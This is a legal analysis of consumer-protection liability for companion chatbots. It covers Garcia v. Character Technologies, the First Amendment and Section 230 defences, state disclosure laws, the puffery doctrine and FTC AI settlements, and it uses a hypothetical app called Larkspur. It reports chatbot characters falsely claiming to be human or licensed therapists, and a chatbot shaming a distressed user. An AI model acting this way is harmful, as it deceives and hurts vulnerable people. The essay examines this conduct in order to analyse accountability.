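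To sue under Florida's deception statute, Garcia had to allege a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages. She also had to allege that the deception had affected Sewell himself. The court accepted that she had described deceptive conduct by alleging that some characters insisted they were real people and others carried labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist".

Only the first kind supported the count. Garcia had alleged that Sewell, like many children his age, lacked the maturity to understand that the Daenerys Targaryen character wasn't real, but she had never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters held licences. The court let the count go ahead because she had properly alleged that the company's "anthropomorphic design decisions" had harmed him. *Garcia* therefore gives some support to the theory about human characteristics, at least where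 a child talks to a character that claims to be real. It doesn't help a plaintiff who saw a false licence claim but can't allege that she or her child believed it.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks the court was wrong about both kinds of conduct. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he classes the characters' insistence that they are real as editorial content rather than marketing, and says the therapist labels sound "more like gameplay". He has a point about the labels, since a platform full of dragon and celebrity characters encourages make-believe. The gameplay argument is less convincing when a user sincerely asks whether a character is a chatbot and the character denies it, because people can only treat something as a game if they can find out that it is one.

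### The free speech defence

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Character Technologies relied on its users' rights as well as its own position. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes the company's argument that the Constitution protects listeners' right "to receive speech regardless of its source". The court agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but "at this stage" it was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech.

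The court reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the defendants hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) do so. They had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the Constitution protects, without showing how it was similar. The court also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which she asked whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they let a language model decide which posts are hateful.

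The court only declined to hold, early in the case, that First Amendment rights attach to the chatbot's output. People often overstate this ruling. In its complaint to regulators three weeks later, the Consumer Federation of America said the court had affirmed that those rights don't attach.

Many lawyers expect other courts to disagree with the ruling. Goldman calls the suggestion that strings of words might not be speech "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong". In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) argues that current doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and sees this as a sign that the doctrine has gone wrong. Two civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

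The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court had decided the question. The district court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The newspaper Dawn reported that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the parties didn't disclose the terms. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may find persuasive but don't have to follow.

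Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment wouldn't protect all of it. A state may ban misleading commercial speech, so a court would have to decide whether "I'm a licensed therapist" was part of selling a service or part of a story. States may have a stronger case under licensing laws. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a licence before treating its residents remotely. The court held that the rule didn't trigger strict First Amendment scrutiny, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*.

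### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. People who sue over a defamatory post therefore generally have to sue its author rather than the website. The protection doesn't cover content that the service helped create or develop.

The *Garcia* order doesn't mention Section 230. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 shouldn't apply to therapist characters, because their creators directly control only the opening greetings and some pre-programmed responses. The groups' own test supports this, since no user provided the North Carolina licence number. A company could answer that users' descriptions and prompts shape every reply, and that the model learned its phrases from other people's writing. But supplying a topic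 is very different from writing the answer. At the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect content an AI generates.

Section 230 is a much better defence for text that a user wrote than for text the chatbot generated. The "Therapist" character on Character.AI claimed in its greeting to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999. If the user who created the character wrote that greeting, the platform has a strong argument that somebody else provided the information, even though the claim is as false as the generated ones. The argument weakens if the company promotes such characters in its own emails, as it did in emails to the groups' testers.

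The two defences are also in tension, because a company that invokes Section 230 is arguing that the words are someone else's, and claiming a right to publish them comes close to admitting that they are its own. Goldman suggests that relying on listeners' rights let the defendants avoid saying who was speaking.

### Statutes on what chatbots must disclose

Some states have directly regulated what chatbots say rather than wait for courts to decide whether it misleads users. The three best-known laws, as enacted in 2025, all require companies to tell users that they aren't talking to a person.

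| Law | Products covered | When the company must disclose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 452 | Chatbots that offer, or that a reasonable person would believe offer, mental health therapy or help | Before first use, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks | State consumer protection division; fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York's AI companion law | Systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship | At the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours if it continues | Attorney general; penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
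| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Whenever a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human; every three hours for users known to be minors | Private suits by injured people for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

Utah's rule comes closest to addressing the conduct in *Garcia*, because it requires a truthful answer when a user asks whether AI is involved. The statute also restricts companies from selling or sharing what users type, so a chatbot's claim that "this stays between us" is somewhat more accurate there. Under California's general rule, but not New York's, a company can argue that no reasonable person would have mistaken its app for a human, which brings back the dispute about what users know.

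A fourth statute, California's AB 489, extends the state's ban on falsely implying that one holds a health care licence to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. It covers a system's functions as well as its advertising. This largely removes the problem of attributing a chatbot's words to the company, since the state needn't show that anyone there wrote or approved them. Other states have gone further. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

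These laws do little to regulate a chatbot's temperament. Larkspur's makers would have complied with New York's disclosure rule if it reminded Dana every three hours that it wasn't human, even if it then told her that her family must be tired of her. She would still need general deception law to hold them to "I'd never judge you".

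## Whether "safe", "supportive" and "non-judgmental" are factual claims or mere praise

If Dana or an attorney general sued over Larkspur's slogan, the company's lawyers would probably answer that nobody takes such words literally. This is the puffery defence. Sellers have always praised their goods, and courts assume that a reasonable buyer ignores praise that is vague or obviously exaggerated, so it can't mislead her. A café that advertises the best coffee in town doesn't have to prove it. (European law has its own exception for exaggeration.)

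In its 1983 letter on deception, the FTC said that it generally wouldn't pursue claims of this kind, but cautioned that it had once refused to excuse the words "electronic miracle" in advertisements for a television antenna. The advertisements grossly exaggerated what the antenna could do, and the phrase made those exaggerations easier to believe.

### What separates praise from fact

Courts look mainly at how specific a statement is. Jon Tigar, a federal judge in San Francisco, set out the usual test in *L.A. Taxi Cooperative, Inc. v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2015). Buyers rely on specific claims rather than general ones, so a claim about a product's "specific or absolute characteristics" may be a statement of fact, while a general, subjective claim is puffery.

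A specific statement is usually one that somebody can test. *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2024), a ruling on Facebook and Instagram by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites an earlier case about data breaches at Yahoo. Yahoo had said that protecting users' information was "paramount" and that it had safeguards that complied with federal regulations. The judge in that case called the first statement puffery but thought customers could reasonably rely on the second. An auditor could check Yahoo's safeguards against the regulations but could not measure how much the company cared about protecting information.

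Context can make vague praise part of a misleading message. "Nutritious" might well be puffery by itself, but an appeals court refused to disregard the word when parents sued Gerber over a toddler snack. The package pictured fruits that allegedly supplied none of the snack's juice, and the court reasoned that "nutritious" added to the package's overall deceptive impression.

Several courts have also held that words which would otherwise be puffery can be deceptive if the speaker knows facts that contradict them. In a case about Takata's defective airbags, a Florida court held that praise for safety features could be deceptive when the speaker had "actual knowledge of the alleged safety defect". Vague words can still have a minimum meaning, so a speaker can know that they're false. A driver who reads that a car is safe may not know what standard the maker has in mind, but will still assume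 that the maker doesn't know of airbags that explode.

The result also depends on whether a judge or a jury decides. In a 2018 case about a nursing-home chain, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that puffery is a question for the finder of fact, often a jury, unless the answer is unusually clear. Other judges reject vague claims before trial fairly often, sometimes including claims about safety. An appeals court threw out a claim based on a cruise line's representation that passengers would be "safely and adequately served", and in a suit against BMW a judge found nothing "specific and measurable" about the word "safely". Early dismissal helps a company a great deal because it usually ends the case before the plaintiff can demand internal records that might show what the company knew.

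### "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza."

In 1995 the restaurant chain Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." Pizza Hut sued under the Lanham Act, the federal law that businesses use against rivals' false advertising, and won a jury verdict. Papa John's appealed, arguing that the slogan was "not a misrepresentation of fact", as Judge E. Grady Jolly recounts in *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000).

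The appeals court agreed that the four words were puffery when they stood alone, since whether one pizza is better than another is a matter of opinion. But Papa John's had also run advertisements saying that it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes and its dough with filtered water, while its competitors used remanufactured tomato paste and tap water. These comparisons gave "better" a specific meaning, so the slogan implied that those differences in ingredients produced a better pizza. The court accepted that this message was misleading.

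According to Casemine's *Papa John's Slogan Misleading*, the court still reversed the verdict for Pizza Hut because the company hadn't shown that the misleading message was material to people's decisions about which pizza to buy. LexPlug's *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* adds that such proof had to come from evidence outside the advertisements, such as a customer survey. This requirement would be a concern for a competing app company that sued Larkspur's makers under the Lanham Act, but much less so for the FTC, which presumes that express claims are material.

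Larkspur's makers could give "supportive" a factual meaning, as Papa John's did with "better". Suppose the store listing added that other companion apps lecture their users about their habits, while Larkspur always responds with encouragement. A buyer would then know what the company meant by "supportive", and a plaintiff could compare the app's replies with that description.

### "Safest rides on the road"

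The Uber case involved a word much closer to Larkspur's. Nineteen California taxi companies sued Uber over advertising that offered the "SAFEST RIDES ON THE ROAD". Uber also added a one-dollar "Safe Rides Fee" to some fares, and a representative told a television station that the company was confident every ride was "safer than a taxi". The taxi companies alleged that Uber's background checks were weaker than theirs. Taxi drivers gave fingerprints, which the authorities compared with state and federal records going back indefinitely, while Uber's contractor took no fingerprints and searched a limited period.

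Tigar called Uber's phrase "GOING THE DISTANCE TO PUT PEOPLE FIRST" puffery because there was no way to measure whether Uber was doing so. He said the same of "BACKGROUND CHECKS YOU CAN TRUST", which made no specific claim about the service. But he thought it was possible to test the claims that Uber set the "strictest safety standards possible", that its safety was "best in class" and that its screening was often more rigorous than the taxi industry's. A reasonable reader of the whole campaign could conclude that an Uber ride was "objectively and measurably safer" than a taxi ride, meaning that passengers were statistically less likely to be harmed.

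Uber also argued that many of its statements were only aspirations because they began with phrases such as "Uber is committed to" or "Uber works hard to". Tigar accepted that a company's remarks about its priorities may be puffery, but he found no rule that opening with such a phrase automatically protects the rest of the statement. When Uber wrote "We are committed to improving the already best in class safety", it still claimed that its safety was best in class. Similarly, a company that wrote "we're committed to keeping Larkspur the kindest companion app" would be claiming that Larkspur is the kindest now.

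Other courts reached different results on almost the same words. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet reports in *XYZ Two Way Radio Service v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2016) that a federal court in New York generally treated Uber's safety statements as puffery, including its commitment to "connecting you to the safest ride on the road". In a case brought by taxi permit holders in Houston and San Antonio, the court accepted the puffery defence for some of Uber's statements and rejected it for others (Tushnet, *Greater Houston Transportation Company v. Uber Technologies*, 2016). A third court let a San Diego cab company's suit over similar claims go ahead (Tushnet, 2017). Because judges have disagreed about one company's slogan, a lawyer couldn't tell Larkspur's makers with much confidence how a court would treat theirs.

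Uber's words were also easier to test than Larkspur's. "Safest" implies a comparison with taxis, and one could in principle count the assaults and crashes per million rides for each. "Safe" has no benchmark, because a companion app might be safe compared with other companion apps, with talking to a stranger online or with talking to nobody, and nothing in the listing indicates which comparison is meant.

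Tigar's ruling decided only that the California taxi companies had alleged enough for their suit to continue. They later dropped it permanently, which Courthouse News describes as typically a sign of an out-of-court settlement, so nobody ever proved whether Uber's rides were the safest.

### Coca-Cola's aspirations

The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued Coca-Cola in Washington, D.C., over statements about sustainability. Some were specific goals, which according to JD Supra included making all the company's packaging recyclable by 2025 and using 50% recycled material. Others were much vaguer. Bloomberg Government's *Coca-Cola Must Face Suit Over Sustainability After Appeal* (2024) quotes a tweet describing business and sustainability as "different facets of the same story". Earth Island argued that together these statements made Coca-Cola seem sustainable, or at least seem to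 be making "serious strides" toward sustainability, while the company relied on single-use plastic on an enormous scale and planned to continue (Tushnet, 2024, *DC Court of Appeals revives greenwashing suit against Coca-Cola*).

The trial judge in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* dismissed the case, partly on the ground that goals can't be true or false. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz quotes the judge's view that courts "cannot be expected to determine whether a company is actually committed" to something like a "world without waste". The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed the decision in 2024, holding that aspirational statements can mislead reasonable consumers by conveying that the speaker is taking steps towards the goal or intends to. It also let Earth Island rely on the overall impression that several statements made together.

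The appeals court's approach avoids the trial judge's difficulty of measuring commitment. A court can compare what the company did about its packaging with what someone pursuing the goal would have done. The same approach would work for a developer's stated aim of making a non-judgmental companion.

But the ruling interprets the District of Columbia's own consumer statute, so courts elsewhere needn't follow it, and it revived the lawsuit without deciding whether Coca-Cola had misled anybody. Earth Island could also point to recycling targets with a percentage and a date, which make it much easier to show that a company isn't trying. Most personality claims include nothing that specific.

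### Social media's promises of safety

The closest match to Larkspur's slogan comes from Instagram, which described itself on its website as a "safe and supportive community". Thirty-four states sued Meta, Instagram's owner, over the effects of its platforms on young people, and most alleged deception as well as unfairness. Meta replied that statements about safety and well-being were opinions.

In October 2024 the Northern District of California partly agreed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that "safe and supportive", taken in isolation, "hardly resembles" a specific and measurable statement of fact. This remark is the best authority that a companion app's lawyers have. But she refused to take the phrase in isolation, and went on to two statements by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram:

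- Mosseri told reporters that Instagram's negative effect on teenagers was "quite small". The states alleged that Meta's own researchers had concluded that the average net effect of its platforms on users was "slightly negative". Gonzalez Rogers held that Mosseri's words might be deceptive in that context.
- Mosseri also discussed Project Daisy, an experiment in which Instagram hid the number of likes on posts. He told the press that "the result was neutral". According to the states, the experiment had reduced the harm that users suffered from comparing themselves with others. Gonzalez Rogers thought this resembled a direct misrepresentation, because it reported the result of a particular study.

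The deception claims could proceed on one actionable statement, meaning one that can support a lawsuit, so Gonzalez Rogers didn't decide which of the others were actionable. She treated the vague statements as part of an alleged "yearslong course of conduct" in which Meta hid risks it knew about. The ruling suggests that "safe and supportive" can add to a case when the same company has made more specific assurances and its internal research contradicts them, but it doesn't establish that a company can be liable for the phrase alone.

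By June 2026 the parties had exchanged evidence, and Meta asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to rule for it without a trial, arguing that 62 of its statements were puffery or aspiration. She refused in a second *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* order (2026), but didn't classify any of the 62, partly because neither side had given her a full list of the statements the states relied on.

Her discussion of another word, "addictive", is more useful for personality claims. Meta's head of safety had told Congress, "I disagree with calling our products addictive." Meta argued that this statement couldn't be false because the main diagnostic manuals don't recognise social media addiction as a disorder. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the company had denied addictiveness in general terms and hadn't mentioned a diagnosis. A reasonable person could understand the denial to mean that Meta didn't design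 its platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively to their own detriment, and a jury could decide whether that was true. She didn't require a consumer survey to show what such a plain denial meant, although another court had wanted evidence of what buyers understood by "biologically appropriate" pet food.

"Non-judgmental" has no official definition either. On this reasoning, that wouldn't defeat a case, because a jury could use the word's ordinary meaning.

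An expert for the states also thought that consumers were particularly likely to rely on Meta's statements about health and safety, because the platforms are technical and Meta knows much more about them than consumers do. Gonzalez Rogers treated this as part of a genuine dispute about materiality for a jury to resolve. Someone buying a chatbot is in at least as weak a position, because she can read her own conversations, but the developer may have tested thousands of others, including some in which the user was in much worse trouble than she has ever been.

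The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when the parties settled. *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026) reports that the agreement covered 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, although only 29 states were in the trial. Meta also agreed to change its products (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) points out that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that there was no verdict. The judge approved the deal with the 29 states the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*), but approving a settlement isn't a finding that the allegations are true. The largest case about whether a technology company can call its product safe therefore ended without a ruling on that question.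 The size of the payment is weak evidence of how a court would treat the word "safe", because the payment also settled claims about the platforms' design and children's data.

In a separate suit brought by New Mexico, a Santa Fe jury found in March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had also engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience (Fortune, 2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the penalty at $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million (Agraz, 2026, *Meta Ordered to Pay $375 Million in New Mexico Child Safety Case*). Meta's lawyers said the company disclosed risks and worked to remove harmful content, PBS News reported, and Meta said it would appeal.

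The New Mexico verdict is the best evidence that ordinary people will treat a company's assurances about safety as factual claims, but it isn't a precedent on puffery. Juries don't explain their reasoning, and this one also heard that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation, so the verdict doesn't show whether the word "safe" alone would have been enough.

Arkansas brought a similar case against TikTok. In May 2024 a state court there refused to hold that Section 230 barred the state's claims about the app's addictiveness. The Northern District of California quotes the Arkansas court's summary of the problem, that TikTok represented its app as safe for minors while knowing from its own studies that its addictive nature harmed them. The quoted passage concerns Section 230, not puffery, but it relies on the same contrast between public assurance and private knowledge that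 allowed the case against Meta to proceed.

### Are personality words a matter of taste?

The best defence of Larkspur's slogan is that people want different things from a friend. Suppose the app had answered Dana's message about drinking by reminding her that she had promised to stop and offering to help her call her sister. Some users would feel supported by that reply, and others would feel judged. If it had told her to be gentle with herself, some of the same people would have complained that it was encouraging her to drink. A court that enforced "supportive" as a factual claim would have to decide how a good friend behaves, and judges and juries have no special ability to do that.

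The law also permits similar praise for people. A pub can advertise friendly staff without becoming liable whenever a barman is rude. It would be strange to hold software to a stricter standard, particularly when its makers have less control over each sentence it produces than a pub landlord has over whom he hires.

This argument is strong for borderline replies, but it doesn't cover the one Dana got. People can disagree about borderline cases of "supportive" and still agree on clear ones. Telling someone who has confided in you that she is weak and that her family must be tired of her is clearly not supportive. A jury could recognise this without a theory of friendship, just as Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could decide whether Meta's platforms were addictive without a diagnosis in a manual.

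The comparison with the pub also leaves out what the customer is paying for. A pub customer can enjoy her beer even if the barman is rude, and she can see his rudeness for herself and leave. Larkspur's subscribers are paying for the personality. The puffery rule depends on the assumption that reasonable buyers don't rely on vague praise, which is hard to believe when the praise describes the main quality for which they chose the product.

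A company may also undermine the defence through its own testing. If Larkspur's developers score thousands of test replies for judgemental language, they have shown that the quality can be measured, at least well enough for their own purposes. If the scores were bad and the company kept the slogan, it would be in much the same position as Meta was alleged to be with its internal research. Larkspur could avoid this by never testing the app, but then it would have no evidence for its claims, and it could be liable for that under deception law too.

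### A ladder of phrases for Larkspur

No court appears to have decided how these principles apply to a companion app's personality, so the grades below are inferences from the cases, and a judge could reasonably disagree with any of them. Each grade is for a phrase that stands alone in the store listing, from a company with no damaging internal research.

| Phrase | Fact that it implies | Closest comparison | Likely to be actionable? |
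|---|---|---|---|
| "a wonderful friend" | Hardly any, beyond the app being pleasant to talk to | Uber's "going the distance to put people first" | Very unlikely |
| "supportive" | The app usually encourages users and doesn't belittle them | Instagram's "safe and supportive community" | Unlikely |
| "non-judgmental" | The app doesn't shame users for what they tell it | Meta's denial that its products were addictive | Could go either way |
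| "never judges you" | Shaming replies don't happen, or almost never do | Uber's "strictest safety standards possible" | More likely than not |
| "safe for teens" | The company has considered the risks to teenagers and knows of no serious danger | Meta's assurances about young users | Likely |
| "tested by psychologists" | Psychologists really tested this app, and didn't find it harmful | Yahoo's claim that its safeguards met federal regulations | Very likely |

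"Non-judgmental" is closer to a factual claim than "supportive" because it rules out shaming, which a reader could mark in a set of transcripts. It's harder to say what would count as a failure to be supportive, since a friend can be supportive by listening, giving advice or changing the subject. The grade for "non-judgmental" is still uncertain because readers would disagree about whether some replies are shaming.

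The word "never" turns a tendency into an absolute claim. The company could respond that people use the word loosely, as when someone says her best friend never judges her. That defense is weaker for Larkspur than it would be for a person, because buyers are used to software that does the same thing every time and are more likely to take a promise about what an app never does literally. A court might still forgive one harsh reply in a million while holding the company to something close to what it wrote.

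"Safe for teens" is vague about the kind of safety, and judges who saw nothing measurable in "safely" might dismiss it. But naming an age group matters because it suggests that the company has considered how teenagers in particular use the app, and because the phrase is aimed at parents deciding whether to allow it. Evidence that the company knew of dangerous replies to teenagers would make this one of the riskiest phrases on the list, as the allegations against Meta illustrate.

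"Tested by psychologists" reports an event rather than a personality trait, and the event either happened or didn't. The claim can also be literally true but misleading, for example if two psychologists tried the app for an afternoon, or if they advised against releasing it. Buyers may infer testing even from words that don't mention it. Tigar cites a dental products case in which the court thought a reasonable consumer might take "safer" to mean the seller had done "some sort of testing".

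Courts read the phrases in a listing together. In Larkspur's slogan, "a safe, supportive friend who never judges", the words "who never judges" help explain what kind of support the company is offering, so "supportive" is riskier there than it would be alone. If the company printed "tested by psychologists" underneath, a buyer might take "safe" and "supportive" as the psychologists' findings.

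## Showing that a description is false or unsupported

If a court accepts that "never judges you" is a factual claim, the FTC can challenge it in two ways. It can prove that the claim is false by showing that Larkspur does judge people, or it can prove that the company had no reasonable basis for the claim when making it. In the second case, the company has broken the law even if Larkspur has never judged anyone.

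To prove that a description is false, the FTC needs evidence about the app's conversations, which are private and may number in the millions. Proving that the description is unsupported mainly requires knowing what testing the company had done, and the FTC can order the company to hand over the results.

### The substantiation rule

The rule comes from a 1972 FTC decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a commentary on the decision, quotes the agency's warning that a claim without a reasonable basis would be unlawful even if it was true.

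The FTC explained its reasoning in a 1984 policy statement. An objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, and consumers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the advertiser had none. Someone who reads "never judges you" can therefore assume that Larkspur doesn't judge people and that the company has checked.

If an advertisement mentions its own support, as in "tests prove" or "doctors recommend", the company must have at least that much. Otherwise the amount of evidence it needs depends on factors that include:

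- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if the claim is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Most of these factors count against Larkspur's makers if they tested nothing. The company sells the app to people who may be lonely or distressed, so a false claim could do real harm. Testing is fairly cheap, because a developer can have one language model play the user in thousands of conversations with another. The last factor is harder to apply, since there is no agreed way to test a chatbot's personality. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) suggests that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

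Claims about health and safety generally need more support than others, according to Kelley Drye's guide for companies, *Advertising and Marketing Standards*. Under FTC staff guidance from 2022, claims that a product improves health usually need randomised controlled trials, which compare people who use the product with similar people who don't. Calling Larkspur a "supportive friend" probably wouldn't require such trials, but saying it "eases depression" would. The claim that it is "safe" falls somewhere in between. If the company recommends Larkspur to people in crisis, a few hundred friendly test chats would be poor support for calling it safe.

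The company must have its evidence before it publishes the claim. The FTC sometimes considers later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered, and how broad an order should be. Larkspur's makers might therefore avoid a lawsuit if tests they ran after Dana complained showed that the app doesn't judge people, but they would still have violated the rule. If the charge is that the claim is false, the date of the evidence doesn't matter.

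Dana may not be able to use the substantiation rule. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio*, a 2003 case about homeopathic remedies, a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs have to prove a claim false, and that only public authorities can demand an advertiser's evidence. In California, she would therefore need to show what Larkspur does, while the attorney general could start by asking what the company knew. European law can put the burden of proof on the trader.

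### The FTC's settled cases about AI claims

The FTC has settled several cases about the advertising of AI products. No court decided whether the allegations were true, but the cases show what kind of evidence the agency considers strong enough to act on.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that accuracy was low because the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing, while users submitted marketing copy.

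A companion app could have the same mismatch between testing and use, although measuring kindness is much harder than comparing 98% with 53%. Larkspur's developers might test the app on cheerful small talk, and the company might then sell it to people who want to talk about their drinking.

IntelliVision said its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. This resembles a character claim because it describes how a system treats people, including those it has not yet encountered. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for the claim. It also alleged that IntelliVision falsely claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. The actual number of people was about 100,000, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

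The FTC's *Decision and Order* against IntelliVision describes the evidence the company needs before making such claims again. Qualified people must run the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the dates, methods, images and results, along with anything that contradicts the results. A similar order against Larkspur's makers might require them to record which subjects their test users raised, who scored the replies and which replies were poor.

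The FTC alleged that Evolv, which sold weapon scanners to schools, falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate then reportedly reached 50%. Evolv might have been able to support each claim at some setting, but it needed to support both at the same setting. Larkspur's makers could have a similar problem with "safe" and "never judges", because meeting one claim can make it harder to meet the other. They would need to test both claims on the same version of the app.

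Evolv had also advertised a test report as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) recounts the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the testers to remove negative information from the report and sponsored lunches at their conferences. A company that advertised its app as "tested by psychologists" would run the same risk if it had edited what the psychologists wrote.

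**NGL Labs** used wording very close to Larkspur's. It called its anonymous messaging app for teenagers a "fun yet safe place" to share feelings "without judgment from friends or societal pressures", and said that "world class AI content moderation" filtered out bullying. The FTC cites a news report that the filter let through messages such as "You're ugly" and "Everyone hates you". FTC staff also wrote that AI-related claims "aren't puffery".

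That comment makes the case sound like a better precedent for Larkspur than it is. NGL's users feared being judged by other people, and the FTC's main allegation about the AI was that the filter didn't work as advertised. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024) forbids NGL from misrepresenting that AI or moderation will filter out cyberbullying "completely or mostly". It doesn't specifically mention "safe" or "without judgment", although it has a general ban on misrepresenting a product's central characteristics.

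DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and hadn't hired lawyers to check its work. This is the closest model for a case against a companion app whose makers did no testing. On this theory, the FTC wouldn't need a transcript of Larkspur insulting a user, because the deception would lie in making the claim without testing it.

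Air AI is the least similar to Larkspur. The company sold "conversational AI" and coaching to small businesses, and its alleged falsehoods were mostly about results and refunds. According to CFO Dive, the FTC alleged in its complaint that customers lost roughly $19 million after hearing that they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days.

| Company | Payment | Main requirements of the order |
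|---|---|---|
| Workado | None | Make no claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence; keep the evidence; email customers about the settlement; report on compliance |
| IntelliVision | None | Make no claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent, documented testing |
| Evolv | None | Make no claims about weapon detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs without evidence; let certain schools cancel their contracts |
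| NGL Labs | $5 million | Keep under-18s off its anonymous messaging apps; don't misrepresent what its AI can do; get clear consent to recurring charges |
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | Make no claims that the service performs like a lawyer without evidence; notify people who subscribed from 2021 to 2023 |
| Air AI | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment, the rest largely suspended because the defendants couldn't pay | Stop selling business opportunities; make no earnings claims without evidence |

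(The Air AI terms are those that the FTC submitted to a federal court for approval.)

Some less prominent terms in FTC orders would be useful in a case about a chatbot's character. The Workado order, as the FTC proposed it, required the company to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against DoNotPay requires the company to keep any evidence that contradicts its advertising, including customer complaints, for five years after an advertisement last appears. If Larkspur's makers had to do both, Dana could see what testing the slogan was based on, and they would be legally required to keep her complaint.

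The orders do much less to compensate customers. Workado's customers got only an email. CyberScoop quotes a draft of it: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims." In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the FTC can't use one of its main types of lawsuit to recover money for past violations. Ferguson thought that even releasing schools from their remaining payments to Evolv was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from that part of the order.

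The main threat to these companies is therefore a second offence. When the FTC announced the Workado settlement, each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. If a court counted every download of Larkspur advertised with a prohibited slogan as a separate violation, the total could quickly grow very large.

A later commission can also undo an order. In late 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, citing a White House directive on AI. But the FTC had accused Rytr of providing a tool that could write fake reviews, not of misdescribing the tool, so the reversal doesn't suggest that the agency has stopped pursuing false claims about AI. In January 2026 it settled with Growth Cave, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). The company had promised software that would "automate nearly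 100%" of running an online course, but the FTC said users had to do much of the work by hand.

### "Never judges you" in numbers

None of these cases shows how often a chatbot can judge people before "never judges you" becomes false. Suppose that one Larkspur conversation in 1,000 contains a judgemental reply, and that a subscriber has 300 conversations in a year. If the conversations are independent of each other, the chance that at least one contains a judgemental reply is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. A million such subscribers would have about 300,000 judgemental conversations a year.

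The company's lawyers would emphasise that 99.9% of conversations are free of judgement, and the FTC's would emphasise the 300,000 that aren't. Both figures are correct, and the result depends on what the company wrote:

- **"Never judges you"** is false. Even if readers allow for some exaggeration, a quarter of subscribers would see the company break its promise within a year.
- **"Designed to be non-judgmental"** is probably true. It describes what the developers did, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 suggests that they did it fairly well. To win, the FTC would need evidence about their work on the app, and not only about its replies.
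- **"Non-judgmental"**, without qualification, describes a general tendency. People call a colleague punctual even if she is late once a year, so one bad conversation in 1,000 probably wouldn't make the description false, while one in ten probably would. No court appears to have said where the line is. The severity of the replies would matter too, since a mild "you should have known better" is very different from what Larkspur wrote to Dana.

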